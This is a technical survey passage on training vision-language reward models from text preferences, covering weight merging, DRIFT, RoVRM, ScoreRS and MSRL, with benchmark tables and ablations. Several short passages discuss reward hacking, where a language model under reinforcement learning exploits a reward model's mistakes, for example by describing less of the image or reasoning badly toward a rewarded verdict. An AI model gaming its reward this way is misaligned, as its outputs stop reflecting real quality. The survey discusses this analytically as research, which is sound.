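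In a second, more speculative step, Ji and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of $R-B$ in each weight matrix and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. At a 5% share, this raised Qwen3-VL's MathVista accuracy to 81.0%, compared with 76.7% for the full update. Random directions of the same size averaged 74.1%, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Across three vision-language models and five benchmarks, the strongest direction beat the full update in 12 of 15 comparisons.

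The improvement depended on how the text model was trained. Keeping only the strongest direction of the update scored 4.3 points higher on MathVista than using the full update when the text model was trained with reinforcement learning, and 0.9 points higher when it was trained with supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. Reward models also learn from a fixed set of examples, so they may benefit less. The method does not change the vision-language model's output layer, and Ji and colleagues did not test it with an imported reward head.

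Their result at a share of 100% is surprising. At that share, every attention and feed-forward matrix comes from the text-only Qwen3-8B-Base plus the enlarged direction, with nothing from image training. The model still scored 75.2% on MathVista, slightly more than the untouched Qwen3-VL. If this is right, Qwen3-VL's image training hardly matters in those matrices, and a Qwen3 reward model might be nearly as easy to merge as a Llama 3.1 one. That is hard to reconcile with the collapse of Qwen2-VL, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

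### Merging unlike architectures

Some models have different architectures but the same ancestor. The vision-language models CogVLM and mPLUG-Owl2, for example, both build on LLaMA. CogVLM has a second copy of the query, key and value weights in each attention layer for image tokens, while mPLUG-Owl2 duplicates the key, value and normalization weights. Du and colleagues merge such models by mapping each weight in one model to its counterpart in the other. Shared weights map to each other, an extra copy maps to the weight it duplicates, and any other new part stays as it is. They then average each mapped pair. Skipping Llama 3.2's cross-attention layers when merging a reward model is a simple case of the same idea.

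Du and colleagues also choose the shares without labelled data. They merge at several values and pick the one at which the answers change least when the share moves to a neighbouring value. They report that 100 unlabelled questions are enough. For a reward model, a developer could count how many rankings flip between neighbouring values. But a merged model that ignored the image and always preferred the longer answer would also have stable rankings, so the developer would also need to check that the model uses the image.

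None of this helps if the language backbones come from different base models. Du and colleagues mention FuseLLM, which combines unrelated language models by training one to imitate the others' predictions. The training used 1.8 billion tokens and took 33 hours, and it transfers behaviour rather than weights.

### Brief fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, uses the text model to guide a short training run instead of merging it. DRIFT starts from the unchanged vision-language model and calculates $\Delta$, the text model's weights minus the vision-language model's. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the training examples. DRIFT adds a push of similar size in the direction of $\Delta$ at every step. The weights move gradually towards the text model while the image examples keep correcting them.

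Qwen2.5-VL was trained on 4,000 visual reasoning problems with worked solutions, with $\Delta$ scaled to match the ordinary training step. Training took about two hours and raised the model's average over six scores from 44.7 to 47.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems reached about 45.1, so most of the gain came from the text model. This scaling is necessary because adding $\Delta$ at full size reduced accuracy on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, to 25.9%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

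Huang and colleagues did not apply DRIFT to a reward model, but it handles the reward head better than the other remedies do. The head can train together with the backbone and adapt to the new hidden states, whereas merging changes the hidden states but not the head. DRIFT requires image preference pairs, probably several thousand. A developer who has those pairs can instead start with weights that have already learned text preferences and train them on images.

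## Starting a scoring reward model from text preferences

Text-preference initialization can start from a text reward model or a vision-language model. To reuse the weights of a finished text reward model, a developer attaches an image encoder to it and trains the combination on image preference pairs. Starting from a vision-language model, the developer trains its language backbone on text preference pairs before moving on to image pairs. This second method reuses only the text preference data, but it doesn't require a text reward model built from a suitable base model.

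### Attaching an image encoder to a text reward model

Meta's vision-language reward model for Llama 3 is the clearest published example of an attached encoder. Meta froze the text backbone and trained the image layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that freezing generally improved accuracy, especially on judgments that depended on an answer's knowledge or language quality, but gives no figures for this comparison. A plausible reason is that image preference pairs are few and narrow in scope, so training the backbone on them would overwrite some of what it had learned from text.

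Before training, Meta's model is built the same way as the weighted average that Li, Lin and colleagues tried at $\lambda = 0$. That average did no better than guessing on RLAIF-V pairs. The RLAIF-V labels are noisy, but the result suggests that much of the accuracy of Meta's model comes from training on image pairs.

Meta's annotators rated pairs of answers on a seven-point scale and could edit the preferred answer to correct its mistakes. An edited answer ranked above the chosen original, which ranked above the rejected answer. The engineers also created rejected answers by changing words that depend on the image, such as numbers or text in the picture. A text reward model often cannot rank the original answer against the altered one, so these pairs train the image layers to affect the score.

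Meta also penalised the squares of the scores to stop them from drifting. The Bradley-Terry loss can't prevent drift by itself, because it depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to each of two scores, 2.0 and 0.5, leaves that loss unchanged but raises the mean squared score from about 2 to 127, so the penalty favours the smaller scores. The penalty may also reduce accuracy. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried a similar penalty, on the square of the two scores' sum, benchmark accuracy fell as they raised its weight from 0 to 0.1.

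Cross-attention is the easiest way to attach an image encoder, because the text reward model's own layers can stay as they are. If the design puts image vectors in the input sequence, the developer would need a connector whose output suits the reward model's backbone, and could borrow one from a closely related vision-language model or train a new one.

### The three phases of RoVRM

RoVRM, which Wang, Gan and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, is the main example of training a vision-language model's own backbone on text preferences. It starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B with a reward head and has three training phases:

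1. The model trains on text preferences from UltraFeedback, without images.
2. It trains on image preference pairs from RLAIF-V in which a written caption replaces each picture.
3. It trains on RLAIF-V pairs with the actual pictures, which enter through LLaVA's image encoder and connector.

The caption phase splits the move from UltraFeedback to RLAIF-V into two smaller changes. UltraFeedback contains general requests, whereas RLAIF-V contains questions about particular scenes and presents those scenes as image vectors instead of words. In the caption phase, the mangosteen question would come with a sentence such as "a bowl of dark purple mangosteens, one of them cut open", and the model learns to prefer the answer that agrees with this description. In the image phase, it has to do the same with a picture instead of a description.

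GPT-4o-mini wrote the captions, except for images in the COCO collection, which already have captions written by people. The caption phase adds no new preferences, since it reuses the answers and labels from the image pairs. It can also add errors, because when a caption omits the detail on which two answers differ, the model trains on a preference that nothing in its input supports.

UltraFeedback has four answers to each instruction, and Wang and colleagues give a loss for rankings of more than two answers. It comes from the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, in which the probability of a ranking $y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_k$ is

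$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

Each factor is the probability of picking the next answer from those that remain. For three answers with scores 2, 1 and 0, the best comes first with probability 0.67, and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73, so the ranking has probability 0.49.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, was 20 times as high in the text phase as in the other two. The lower rate in the later phases probably helps the model keep the preferences it learned from text while it adapts to images.

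### How RoVRM selects its text data

Some text preferences may conflict with the preferences that matter for images. An annotator may prefer the more imaginative of two stories, while a good description of a photograph should contain only what is there. Wang and colleagues therefore trained on only part of UltraFeedback, which they selected by comparing the samples' gradients. A sample's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the weights, so training on two samples with similar gradients changes the model in similar ways, even if their topics are unrelated.

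The selection works backwards from the image data:

1. Train a temporary reward model briefly on 5,000 samples, of which 2,000 come from the data to be filtered and 3,000 from the data of the next phase.
2. Compute each sample's gradient in this model and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients.
3. Measure each sample's average distance to 5,000 representative samples from the next phase, and keep the samples with the smallest distances.

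Wang and colleagues first chose the caption samples closest to the image data, and then the text samples closest to the chosen caption samples. They measured distance by optimal transport, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another:

$$\mathrm{OT}(g,g') = \min_{\gamma}\int C(z,z')\,d\gamma(z,z').$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for how much weight to move from each position $z$ to each position $z'$, and $C$ is the cost of moving one unit between them. Suppose one distribution has all its weight at position 0, and another has half at 0 and half at 4. The lowest-cost plan moves half a unit a distance of 4, so the cost is 2.

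Wang and colleagues don't explain how they apply optimal transport to gradients. Between two single points, optimal transport is just the ordinary distance, which they treat as a separate, less successful method, so they must represent each gradient as some kind of distribution.

The final data mix had 20,000 text samples and 10,000 caption samples. In runs with three random seeds, 20,000 text samples gave better results than 40,000. A text sample is probably an instruction with all its ranked answers rather than a single pair, because the selection step processed about 57,000 samples, while UltraFeedback has 340,000 pairs.

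### Best-of-eight results and human evaluation

Wang and colleagues compared RoVRM with a reward model trained only on the 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs. In separate experiments, they used each reward model for best-of-eight sampling with LLaVA-1.5-7B and to train LLaVA-1.5-7B by reinforcement learning.

AMBER has about a thousand images, each with a list of the objects in it. Its hallucination rate is the share of answers that mention something that isn't in the image, and its coverage is the share of the listed objects that the answers mention. LLaVA-Bench has 60 varied questions. GPT-4 scores each answer relative to a reference answer, so scores can exceed 100. The MM-Instruct win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which GPT-4 preferred the tested model's answer over LLaVA-1.5-13B's.

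| | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Instruct win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no reward model | 37.1 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| **Best of eight**, image pairs only | 29.0 | 50.8 | 73.6 | 57.7 |
| RoVRM | 23.9 | 53.2 | 82.0 | 61.9 |
| **Reinforcement learning**, image pairs only | 29.1 | 49.1 | 72.8 | 51.1 |
| RoVRM | 23.4 | 48.2 | 78.3 | 58.7 |

With best-of-eight sampling, RoVRM raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 8.4 points over the image-only reward model and lowered the AMBER hallucination rate by 5.1 points. The AMBER result is more reliable because LLaVA-Bench is so small. Wang and colleagues also chose how much text and caption data to use based on results on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Instruct, which may have inflated RoVRM's scores on both.

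RoVRM also improved the answers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, although the reward model was built from the 7B version. The 13B model's best-of-eight score on LLaVA-Bench was 89.8 with RoVRM and 84.0 with the image-only reward model. Its hallucination rate on AMBER was 22.8% with RoVRM and 26.6% with the image-only model.

Two people then compared answers to the 60 LLaVA-Bench questions and 99 MM-Instruct questions.

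| | RoVRM better | Image-only better | Tie | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 60 | 35 | 64 | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69 | 38 | 52 | 0.0035 |

Excluding ties, people preferred RoVRM's answers in a little under two thirds of comparisons in both settings, so the gain isn't just a quirk of GPT-4's scoring. But ties were common, and the advantage is moderate.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with vision. In one published example, the question asks for the brand of a blueberry yogurt. The image-only reward model chose an answer that named a brand, while RoVRM chose one saying the brand was unclear. In another, the user asks how a film ends. The model trained with the image-only reward model replied that the picture didn't provide the ending, while the one trained with RoVRM recognized *Titanic* and told the story. Text preference data can teach a model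 both to be cautious about uncertain facts and to use background knowledge. Wang and colleagues picked these examples to show RoVRM at its best, and they don't report a test with the image removed or replaced. Such a test would separate better judgment of text from better use of the picture.

They don't report accuracy on VL-RewardBench or Multimodal RewardBench either, so RoVRM's results can't be compared directly with those of the merged models.

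### Which parts of the training matter

To find out which parts of the training were responsible, Wang and colleagues removed or changed one at a time.

| | Best of eight: LLaVA-Bench | Best of eight: AMBER hallucination | RL: LLaVA-Bench | RL: AMBER hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs only | 73.6 | 29.0 | 72.8 | 29.1 |
| RoVRM | 82.0 | 23.9 | 78.3 | 23.4 |
| without the text phase | 71.3 | 26.7 | 73.0 | 35.0 |
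| without the caption phase | 78.0 | 24.9 | 76.1 | 28.2 |
| with random selection | 77.2 | 26.9 | 74.2 | 24.3 |
| with all text and caption data | 80.6 | 25.1 | 75.2 | 32.2 |
| with all three phases mixed together | 74.1 | 31.1 | 68.0 | 38.5 |

The text phase matters most. Without it, the best-of-eight score on LLaVA-Bench drops by 10.7 points to 71.3, slightly below that of the image-only reward model. Captions therefore can't replace text preferences, which makes sense because they only restate the image pairs. After the text phase, though, captions add 4 points to the best-of-eight score and reduce hallucination under reinforcement learning by nearly 5 points.

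The effect of data selection is harder to interpret. In best-of-eight sampling, training on all the data was almost as good as training on the selected subset. Under reinforcement learning, however, using all the data gave a hallucination rate of 32.2%, higher than using no text. Random selection lowered the rate to 24.3%, close to the 23.4% achieved with optimal transport. Most of this benefit seems to come from using less auxiliary data rather than from choosing it well. On LLaVA-Bench, however, optimal transport scored 4 to 5 points higher than random selection in both settings.

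Cosine similarity between gradients gave a best-of-eight score of 78.9 on LLaVA-Bench, while ordinary distance (76.6) and Kullback-Leibler divergence (75.4) did no better than random selection. Gradient-based selection is therefore probably not worth the effort without the right distance measure.

The source of the text also matters. Replacing UltraFeedback with 10,000 pairs from the Alpaca preference dataset gave a best-of-eight LLaVA-Bench score of 80.6, so a small dataset provided most of the gain. A dataset of 44,000 pairs about helpfulness reached 79.3, but reinforcement learning with it gave a hallucination rate of 32.7% and an MM-Instruct win rate of 47.0%, both worse than with image pairs alone. Emphasizing helpfulness may reward more detailed answers even when the image doesn't support the added detail.

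Mixing all the data in a single run gave the worst results in most columns of the table. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the right proportions. The runs that trained in separate phases also lowered the learning rate in later phases, so data order may not be the only cause. Mixing isn't always harmful, since Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained BaseReward, a strong reward model, on a mixture of text and image pairs.

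### How many image pairs are still needed

Text training greatly reduced the number of image pairs RoVRM needed. Wang and colleagues varied this number from 0 to 40,000 and measured the results on LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination. With 5,000 image pairs, RoVRM roughly matched the reward model trained on all 83,000 pairs without text training. A small team could collect human labels for 5,000 pairs, but hardly for 83,000.

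It is unclear how much of this saving comes from the text preferences. The AI-labelled pairs in RLAIF-V are fairly similar to one another, so a model trained on 5,000 of them without any text preferences might also do nearly as well as one trained on all the pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

RoVRM did worse when trained without image preference pairs, especially in reinforcement learning. Without those pairs, it is a text reward model that can accept images. Its image encoder and connector still work as they did in LLaVA, but it has not been trained to lower the score of an answer that contradicts the picture. A merged reward model has not been trained on image preferences either, so it may also do badly in reinforcement learning.

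If a few thousand image pairs are enough, choosing good ones matters more. Li, Fan and colleagues found that a reward model's training pairs can affect its usefulness without changing its benchmark score. They split their edited captions into two halves by whether CLIP, a model that compares images with text, could detect the edit, and trained a linear head on each half. The heads had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

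They then retrained a head on answers from the model it was meant to improve, using cheap automatic checks to label the answers. When used to choose among that model's captions, this head reduced hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell. A developer following RoVRM's recipe might therefore benefit more from a few thousand of the target model's mistakes than from a general dataset, though nobody appears to have tested this after training on text preferences.

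### Behaviour under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-eight sampling, because the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as especially pronounced for images, because visual evidence is hard to verify with a reward that depends only on text or only weakly on the image. In its experiments, larger models and rewards that take the correct answer into account reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it.

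Wang and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 50,000 instructions. They rescaled each score by the mean and variance of the previous 1,000 scores, which removes most differences in scale between reward models. For the first 30 steps they trained only the value model, which estimates future reward, so that its poor early estimates wouldn't damage the language model.

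RoVRM kept most of its lead over the image-only reward model in this harder test. On LLaVA-Bench, the lead was 5.5 points, down from 8.4 in best-of-eight sampling, while on AMBER hallucination it grew slightly, from 5.1 to 5.7 points. Training was also more stable across three seeds, with less of the decline that occurs when a language model over-optimizes an imperfect reward.

After reinforcement learning, part of the drop in hallucination came from answers that described less of the image. With RoVRM, AMBER coverage, which measures how many of the real objects an answer mentions, fell from 50.3% to 48.2%. Best-of-eight sampling with RoVRM instead raised coverage to 53.2%, and the answers also mentioned fewer invented objects. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, reinforcement learning lowered coverage from 50.6% to 47.7% with RoVRM and to 41.1% with the image-only reward model.

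The way the experiment chose checkpoints is a weakness. Wang and colleagues evaluated the language model every 100 steps and kept the version that the reward model under test scored highest on 1,000 validation questions. This method can't detect whether the language model is exploiting the reward model. The final models did improve on independent benchmarks, but an earlier checkpoint might have been better.

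A phase of training on text preferences also improved image results with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO on image pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER hallucination rate to 22.2%, and DPO with RoVRM's three phases reduced it to 17.6%. The MM-Instruct win rate rose from 56.1% to 73.9%.

### Why backbone divergence is not a problem, and what training costs

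RoVRM trains one backbone and its reward head together, with no second backbone to merge, so backbone divergence cannot arise. In principle, it works just as well for vision-language models that are risky to merge, such as the Qwen family.

Text training can still harm a model's ability to use images, because its weight updates depend only on text and some may weaken the processing of image vectors. The image phase may repair this damage, but a merged model doesn't go through that phase.

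This approach requires training, which Wang and colleagues did on eight A800 graphics cards, whereas Li, Lin and colleagues computed their merges on ordinary processors. The text and caption phases add 30,000 samples to the 83,000 image pairs. Selecting those samples takes about 51 GPU-hours, most of it spent computing gradients. In Wang and colleagues' results, picking the 30,000 samples at random still worked better than using image pairs alone on all the measures in the table above.

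RoVRM's method also can't use the weights of an existing text reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, learned from 26 million curated pairs, and training a vision-language model on that many would be expensive. If the developer of a text reward model publishes the weights but not the data, others can reuse the model only by merging its weights or attaching an image encoder.

### Tests on newer models

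LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and its answers are poor by current standards. A reward model can help more when the answers are bad, so RoVRM's gains might be smaller with a better vision-language model. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers from LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 successor that processes images at higher resolution.

| | Best of eight: LLaVA-Bench | Best of eight: AMBER hallucination | RL: LLaVA-Bench | RL: AMBER hallucination |
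|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-NeXT-7B**, no reward model | 85.7 | 52.8 | 85.7 | 52.8 |
| image pairs only | 99.1 | 44.3 | 87.1 | 34.2 |
| RoVRM | 106.1 | 32.8 | 91.7 | 30.3 |
| **LLaVA-NeXT-13B**, no reward model | 100.5 | 54.4 | 100.5 | 54.4 |
| image pairs only | 100.8 | 44.0 | 101.5 | 34.7 |
| RoVRM | 102.4 | 40.2 | 106.7 | 30.9 |

RoVRM was ahead in every column, although its best-of-eight lead on LLaVA-Bench shrank to 1.6 points for the 13B model. These results show that the benefit isn't limited to LLaVA-1.5's answers. They are weaker evidence about newer reward models, because Wang and colleagues name only LLaVA-1.5-7B as a starting point for the reward model. The weights they released, on a page called *Robust Visual Reward Model*, are also for that version.

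In *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ScoreRS, a reward model for satellite and aerial images, from the newer Qwen2-VL-7B. They first trained only the new reward head on text preferences from UltraFeedback, then the head and the image encoder on 72,000 pairs of image captions, and finally the whole model on pairs of answers to questions about images. The backbone was never trained on text preferences, so the text stage could transfer only what fits in a reward head of a few thousand weights.

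Muhtar and colleagues describe this text stage as crucial for stable training. They report 93.0% accuracy on their own test pairs, compared with 82.1% when they trained on captions and answers together. But both versions began with the text stage, so the 11-point gain comes from the order of the image data. They don't report a run with an untrained reward head, which would have shown what the text stage contributes.

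Their use of ScoreRS in reinforcement learning avoids a weakness of Bradley-Terry scores. For an open-ended question with a reference answer $y^*$, they give a new answer $y$ the reward

$$1-e^{-\beta\,(r(x,y)-r(x,y^*))}$$

if it scores higher than the reference, and zero otherwise. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward approaches 1. Subtracting the reference score cancels any shift common to all answers to that question. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores 2.0 against a reference of 0.5 earns 0.78, and it earns the same if both scores are ten points higher.

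Reinforcement learning with ScoreRS as the reward for open-ended questions and exact checks for the others raised accuracy on LHRS-Bench, a test of knowledge about satellite images, from 66.3% to 69.1%. Exact checks alone lowered it to 65.7%. ScoreRS is therefore useful as a reward, but most of its preference data involved images.

The best evidence that text preferences help a newer vision-language model comes from generative reward models. MSRL, by Wang, Huo and colleagues, uses the same order of text, captions and images, but its model writes a verdict instead of outputting a score.

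## Starting a generative reward model from text preferences

A generative reward model is easier to start from text preferences than a scoring model because it writes its judgment in words. It keeps the vision-language model's word-prediction layer, so the developer doesn't have to attach a reward head or fit one to a changed backbone. For both text pairs and image pairs, it outputs some reasoning followed by "A" or "B". It learns to judge text in the same layers that it later uses to judge answers about images.

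The main example is MSRL (multi-stage reinforcement learning). Wang and colleagues built it from the open vision-language model InternVL3.5, in four sizes from 1 to 14 billion weights. Several of them had also worked on RoVRM.

### The five training runs of MSRL

The code Wang and colleagues released splits the training into five runs, each starting from the weights the previous run produced.

| Run | Training data | What stands for the image | Method |
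|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons | no image | imitation |
| Text | 400,000 text preferences | no image | reinforcement learning |
| Captions | 19,442 image and video preferences | a caption | reinforcement learning |
| Distillation | reasoning written by the caption-trained model | the image or video | imitation |
| Images and videos | 20,038 image and video preferences | the image or video | reinforcement learning |

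The first, supervised stage of training uses HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset with written reasons. This stage teaches the model to put its reasoning in one marked field and its verdict in another.

The text run then uses 400,000 examples from a set of about a million. That set includes AI-written reasoning, but Wang and colleagues used only the preference labels because they had found that training a model to imitate large amounts of reasoning generalized less well than reinforcement learning. The image encoder and connector stay frozen in both text runs.

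In the text run the model writes its own reasoning and earns the reward

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

The first term of the reward is 1 if the output has the required fields, and the second is 1 if the verdict matches the label. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model judge each pair eight times and compares each reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the request is to explain why exercise is good for mental health. The answer labeled better mentions stress, mood and sleep, and the other is just "Exercise is good." If all eight outputs have the right format and the model picks the better answer in six of them, the average reward is 1.75. The six correct outputs are 0.25 above the average and become more likely, while the two wrong ones are 0.75 below it and become less likely. If all eight verdicts were the same, the rewards would be equal and the model would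 learn nothing from the pair.

This reward checks only the format and the final letter, so faulty reasoning that leads to the right verdict still earns full credit. A sample output from the finished model shows the result. Asked to judge answers about what protects a building from the people outside, the model calls the building historic in its own caption, then criticizes one answer for assuming that it is historic.

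The reward doesn't check for position bias either, although the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. *MJ1* (2026), another generative judge trained by imitation and then GRPO, adds a consistency reward for preferring the same answer when the two answers swap places.

### Moving from captions to images

For the caption run, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe each image or video. The examples cover four tasks: judging answers about images, judging answers about videos, comparing generated images and comparing generated videos. The model has to name the task before it starts reasoning and gets an extra reward of 0.2 for naming it correctly.

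Wang and colleagues mixed in one text example for every five captioned ones to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from text. They tested several proportions on a version of VL-RewardBench with GPT-5 captions in place of the images. Accuracy was 74.6% with no text examples, 73.8% with equal numbers of each, 75.5% with four captioned examples per text example, and 75.2% with five. With 1,250 pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the test doesn't show that the added text helped.

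All these scores are far above those of the captioning baseline in the merging experiment, which stayed below 50%. The captions and the judge were both better here, so captioning may be a stronger alternative to merging than that experiment suggested, at least for a developer with access to a very good captioning model.

The distillation run teaches the model to reason about a picture as it already does about a caption. For each training example, it works as follows:

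1. The caption-trained model judges the pair several times with the caption available.
2. The majority verdict becomes the label, and outputs that disagree with it are discarded.
3. Of the remaining outputs in the correct format, the one with the highest confidence becomes the target.
4. The model receives the actual picture and learns to write the caption followed by the target output.

The loss in the last step is $-\log \pi_\theta([c, o^*] \mid s)$, where $s$ is the example, including its picture, $c$ is the caption, and $o^*$ is the chosen output. For the photograph of mangosteens, the model would learn to write that the bowl contains dark purple mangosteens and then explain why the answer "pitaya" is wrong.

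Distillation uses the majority vote as its label, so it needs no separate preference labels. But an incomplete caption can make the majority wrong, and the model then learns the wrong verdict. The captions also add visual knowledge from GPT-5, so some of the model's gains in this run come from neither text nor image preferences.

In the last run, the model still writes a caption before it judges. Both answers are in its prompt, so it can describe the detail on which they differ, and it can attend to the picture while writing its verdict. A text reward model that receives a finished caption can do neither. According to the data table Wang and colleagues published with the paper, only 8,000 of the 20,038 examples in this run are questions about images. The rest involve videos or generated images.

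### Results

Wang and colleagues trained two baselines from the same InternVL3.5 models on the same multimodal preference data. One is a scoring model, and the other is a generative model that outputs its verdict without reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench macro average | Multimodal RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
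| **4 billion weights**, scoring baseline | 54.4 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| generative baseline | 56.6 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| MSRL | 62.4 | 80.5 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 73.9 |
| **8 billion weights**, scoring baseline | 54.8 | 75.6 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| generative baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 76.2 |
| MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 80.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter MSRL model beat the generative baseline by 9.3 points on VL-RewardBench and 4.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench. Taking the majority of 16 verdicts raised its scores to 77.5% and 81.3%, but took 16 times the compute.

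The gains behind the averages are uneven. On VL-RewardBench, the 8B model improved by 18.2 points on general pairs but only 3.7 on hallucination. Weighting the categories by size, which reduces the influence of the small general category, puts overall accuracy at about 76.8% for MSRL, 6.4 points above the baseline's 70.4%. On Multimodal RewardBench, about 70% of the gain comes from safety, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 96.4%. The combined score for general questions and reasoning fell slightly, from 65.7% to 64.2%.

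Large gains on general helpfulness and safety are to be expected from text preferences, because these judgments often depend more on an answer's wording than on the picture. The 4B model fits this explanation less well, since it gained 15.1 points on hallucination and only 5.8 on general pairs.

MSRL also improved results on tasks further from text. Across four tests covering generated images, generated videos and answers about videos, the 8B model averaged 80.7%, compared with 74.3% for the generative baseline.

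Wang and colleagues' abstract in the proceedings of the computer vision conference CVPR reports VL-RewardBench scores of 68.5% for the baseline and 74.8% for MSRL, but the preprint and the code page both report 66.6% and 75.9%. None of the three explains the difference. Switching from macro average to overall accuracy can't account for it, because that would give about 70.4% and 76.8%, but new training runs or a changed evaluation might. Until someone reproduces the result, it is safer to cite a gain of six to nine points than to rely on the larger figure.

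Wang and colleagues report that MSRL beat both baselines at all four sizes, from 1 to 14 billion weights, and that larger models benefited more from the text stage. The printed results for the models with 4 and 8 billion weights don't show this trend. The smaller model gained 9.2 points in macro average and the larger one 9.3, and they gained 4.6 and 4.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench. The smaller model gained nearly twice as much as the larger one in overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

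MSRL improved substantially with only 5,000 examples in the last run. RoVRM likewise needed only about 5,000 image pairs after training on text.

### Which stages matter

To measure the contribution of each stage, Wang and colleagues left out one at a time and retrained the 8B model.

| | VL-RewardBench macro average | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRL, all stages | 75.9 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 |
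| without the text stage | 68.8 | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| without the caption run | 74.3 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| without distillation | 73.4 | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 |
| without the final multimodal stage | 72.6 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 |

The text stage matters most. Removing it lowers the score by 7.1 points, with the largest drop on general pairs. The 7.1-point drop is a fairer estimate of the stage's value than the 9.3-point lead over the generative baseline, because that baseline had no reinforcement learning, captions or written reasoning. Each of the other steps adds 1.6 to 3.3 points.

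Without the final stage, and so without any reinforcement learning on images, the model scored 72.6%, 6 points above the generative baseline. Its training still used multimodal preferences. As in RoVRM, the captioned pairs keep their labels, so the model learned which answers annotators had preferred for those pictures. It also saw real images during distillation. The result shows that the model can learn much of the information in the labels through captions, but not that text preferences can replace the labels.

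With the caption run included, MSRL may have used more labelled pairs than the final run contains. Wang and colleagues sampled the data for the two runs separately from the same six datasets. The caption run has 4,323 pairs of answers about videos and the final run has 2,343, so at least 1,980 video pairs appear only in the caption run. If the two samples hardly overlap, MSRL used nearly 40,000 labelled multimodal pairs. The comparison is still fair if the baselines were trained on both samples. They may have been, because Wang and colleagues describe the scoring baseline's data as the complete labelled set.

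The 7.1-point loss from removing the text stage is also hard to interpret, because this removed both the supervised start and the 400,000 text preferences. The model then began reinforcement learning on captions with no practice in writing structured comparisons, which may explain some of the loss. A run that kept the supervised start's 40,000 worked examples but dropped the 400,000 preferences would separate the two effects.

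### How far a small text-only start can go

An experiment with a different model suggests that the supervised start could account for much of the gain. In *Flex-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 text comparisons with written reasoning and no image preferences. Its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 36.3% to 48.6%. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 43.4% in the hallucination category and from 48.2% to 62.9% in the reasoning category.

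That is still below 50% overall, and Qwen2.5-VL is weak at judging, so it has more to gain than a model already trained on image preferences. But if 1,000 examples can add 12 points, the 40,000 in MSRL's supervised start were very likely important.

When Ko and colleagues trained the model to give its verdict before its reasons, it reached only 39.3%, so most of the benefit came from reasoning before deciding. A scoring reward model can't do this in writing, so text preferences may be more useful to generative reward models than to scoring ones, although no experiment described here compares the two directly.

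As Ko and colleagues added text training examples, their model got better at judging text but worse on two benchmarks that involve images. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. MSRL trained on hundreds of times as much text and still improved. One reason may be that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which probably changes the weights less than imitating another model's writing does. Ko and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since examples to which the model already assigned high probability caused less forgetting. Alternatively, MSRL's text stage may have harmed the model's vision, and the later runs may have repaired it. The ablations can't rule this out, because none of them stops after the text stage.

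Evidence from outside reward modelling suggests that this kind of text training transfers. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also takes in sound and video, on text alone, first with supervised training and then with GRPO. The model's score on OmniGAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools, rose from 3.6 to 13.1, close to the 13.3 from multimodal training.

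Preference training can also damage vision when the training data include images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that preference fine-tuning weakens visual understanding in reward models for generated images, even if they start from strong vision-language models. Its remedy is to train on visual reasoning as well. Anyone following MSRL's recipe should therefore test the model's visual understanding after each training run, as well as its accuracy on preference pairs.

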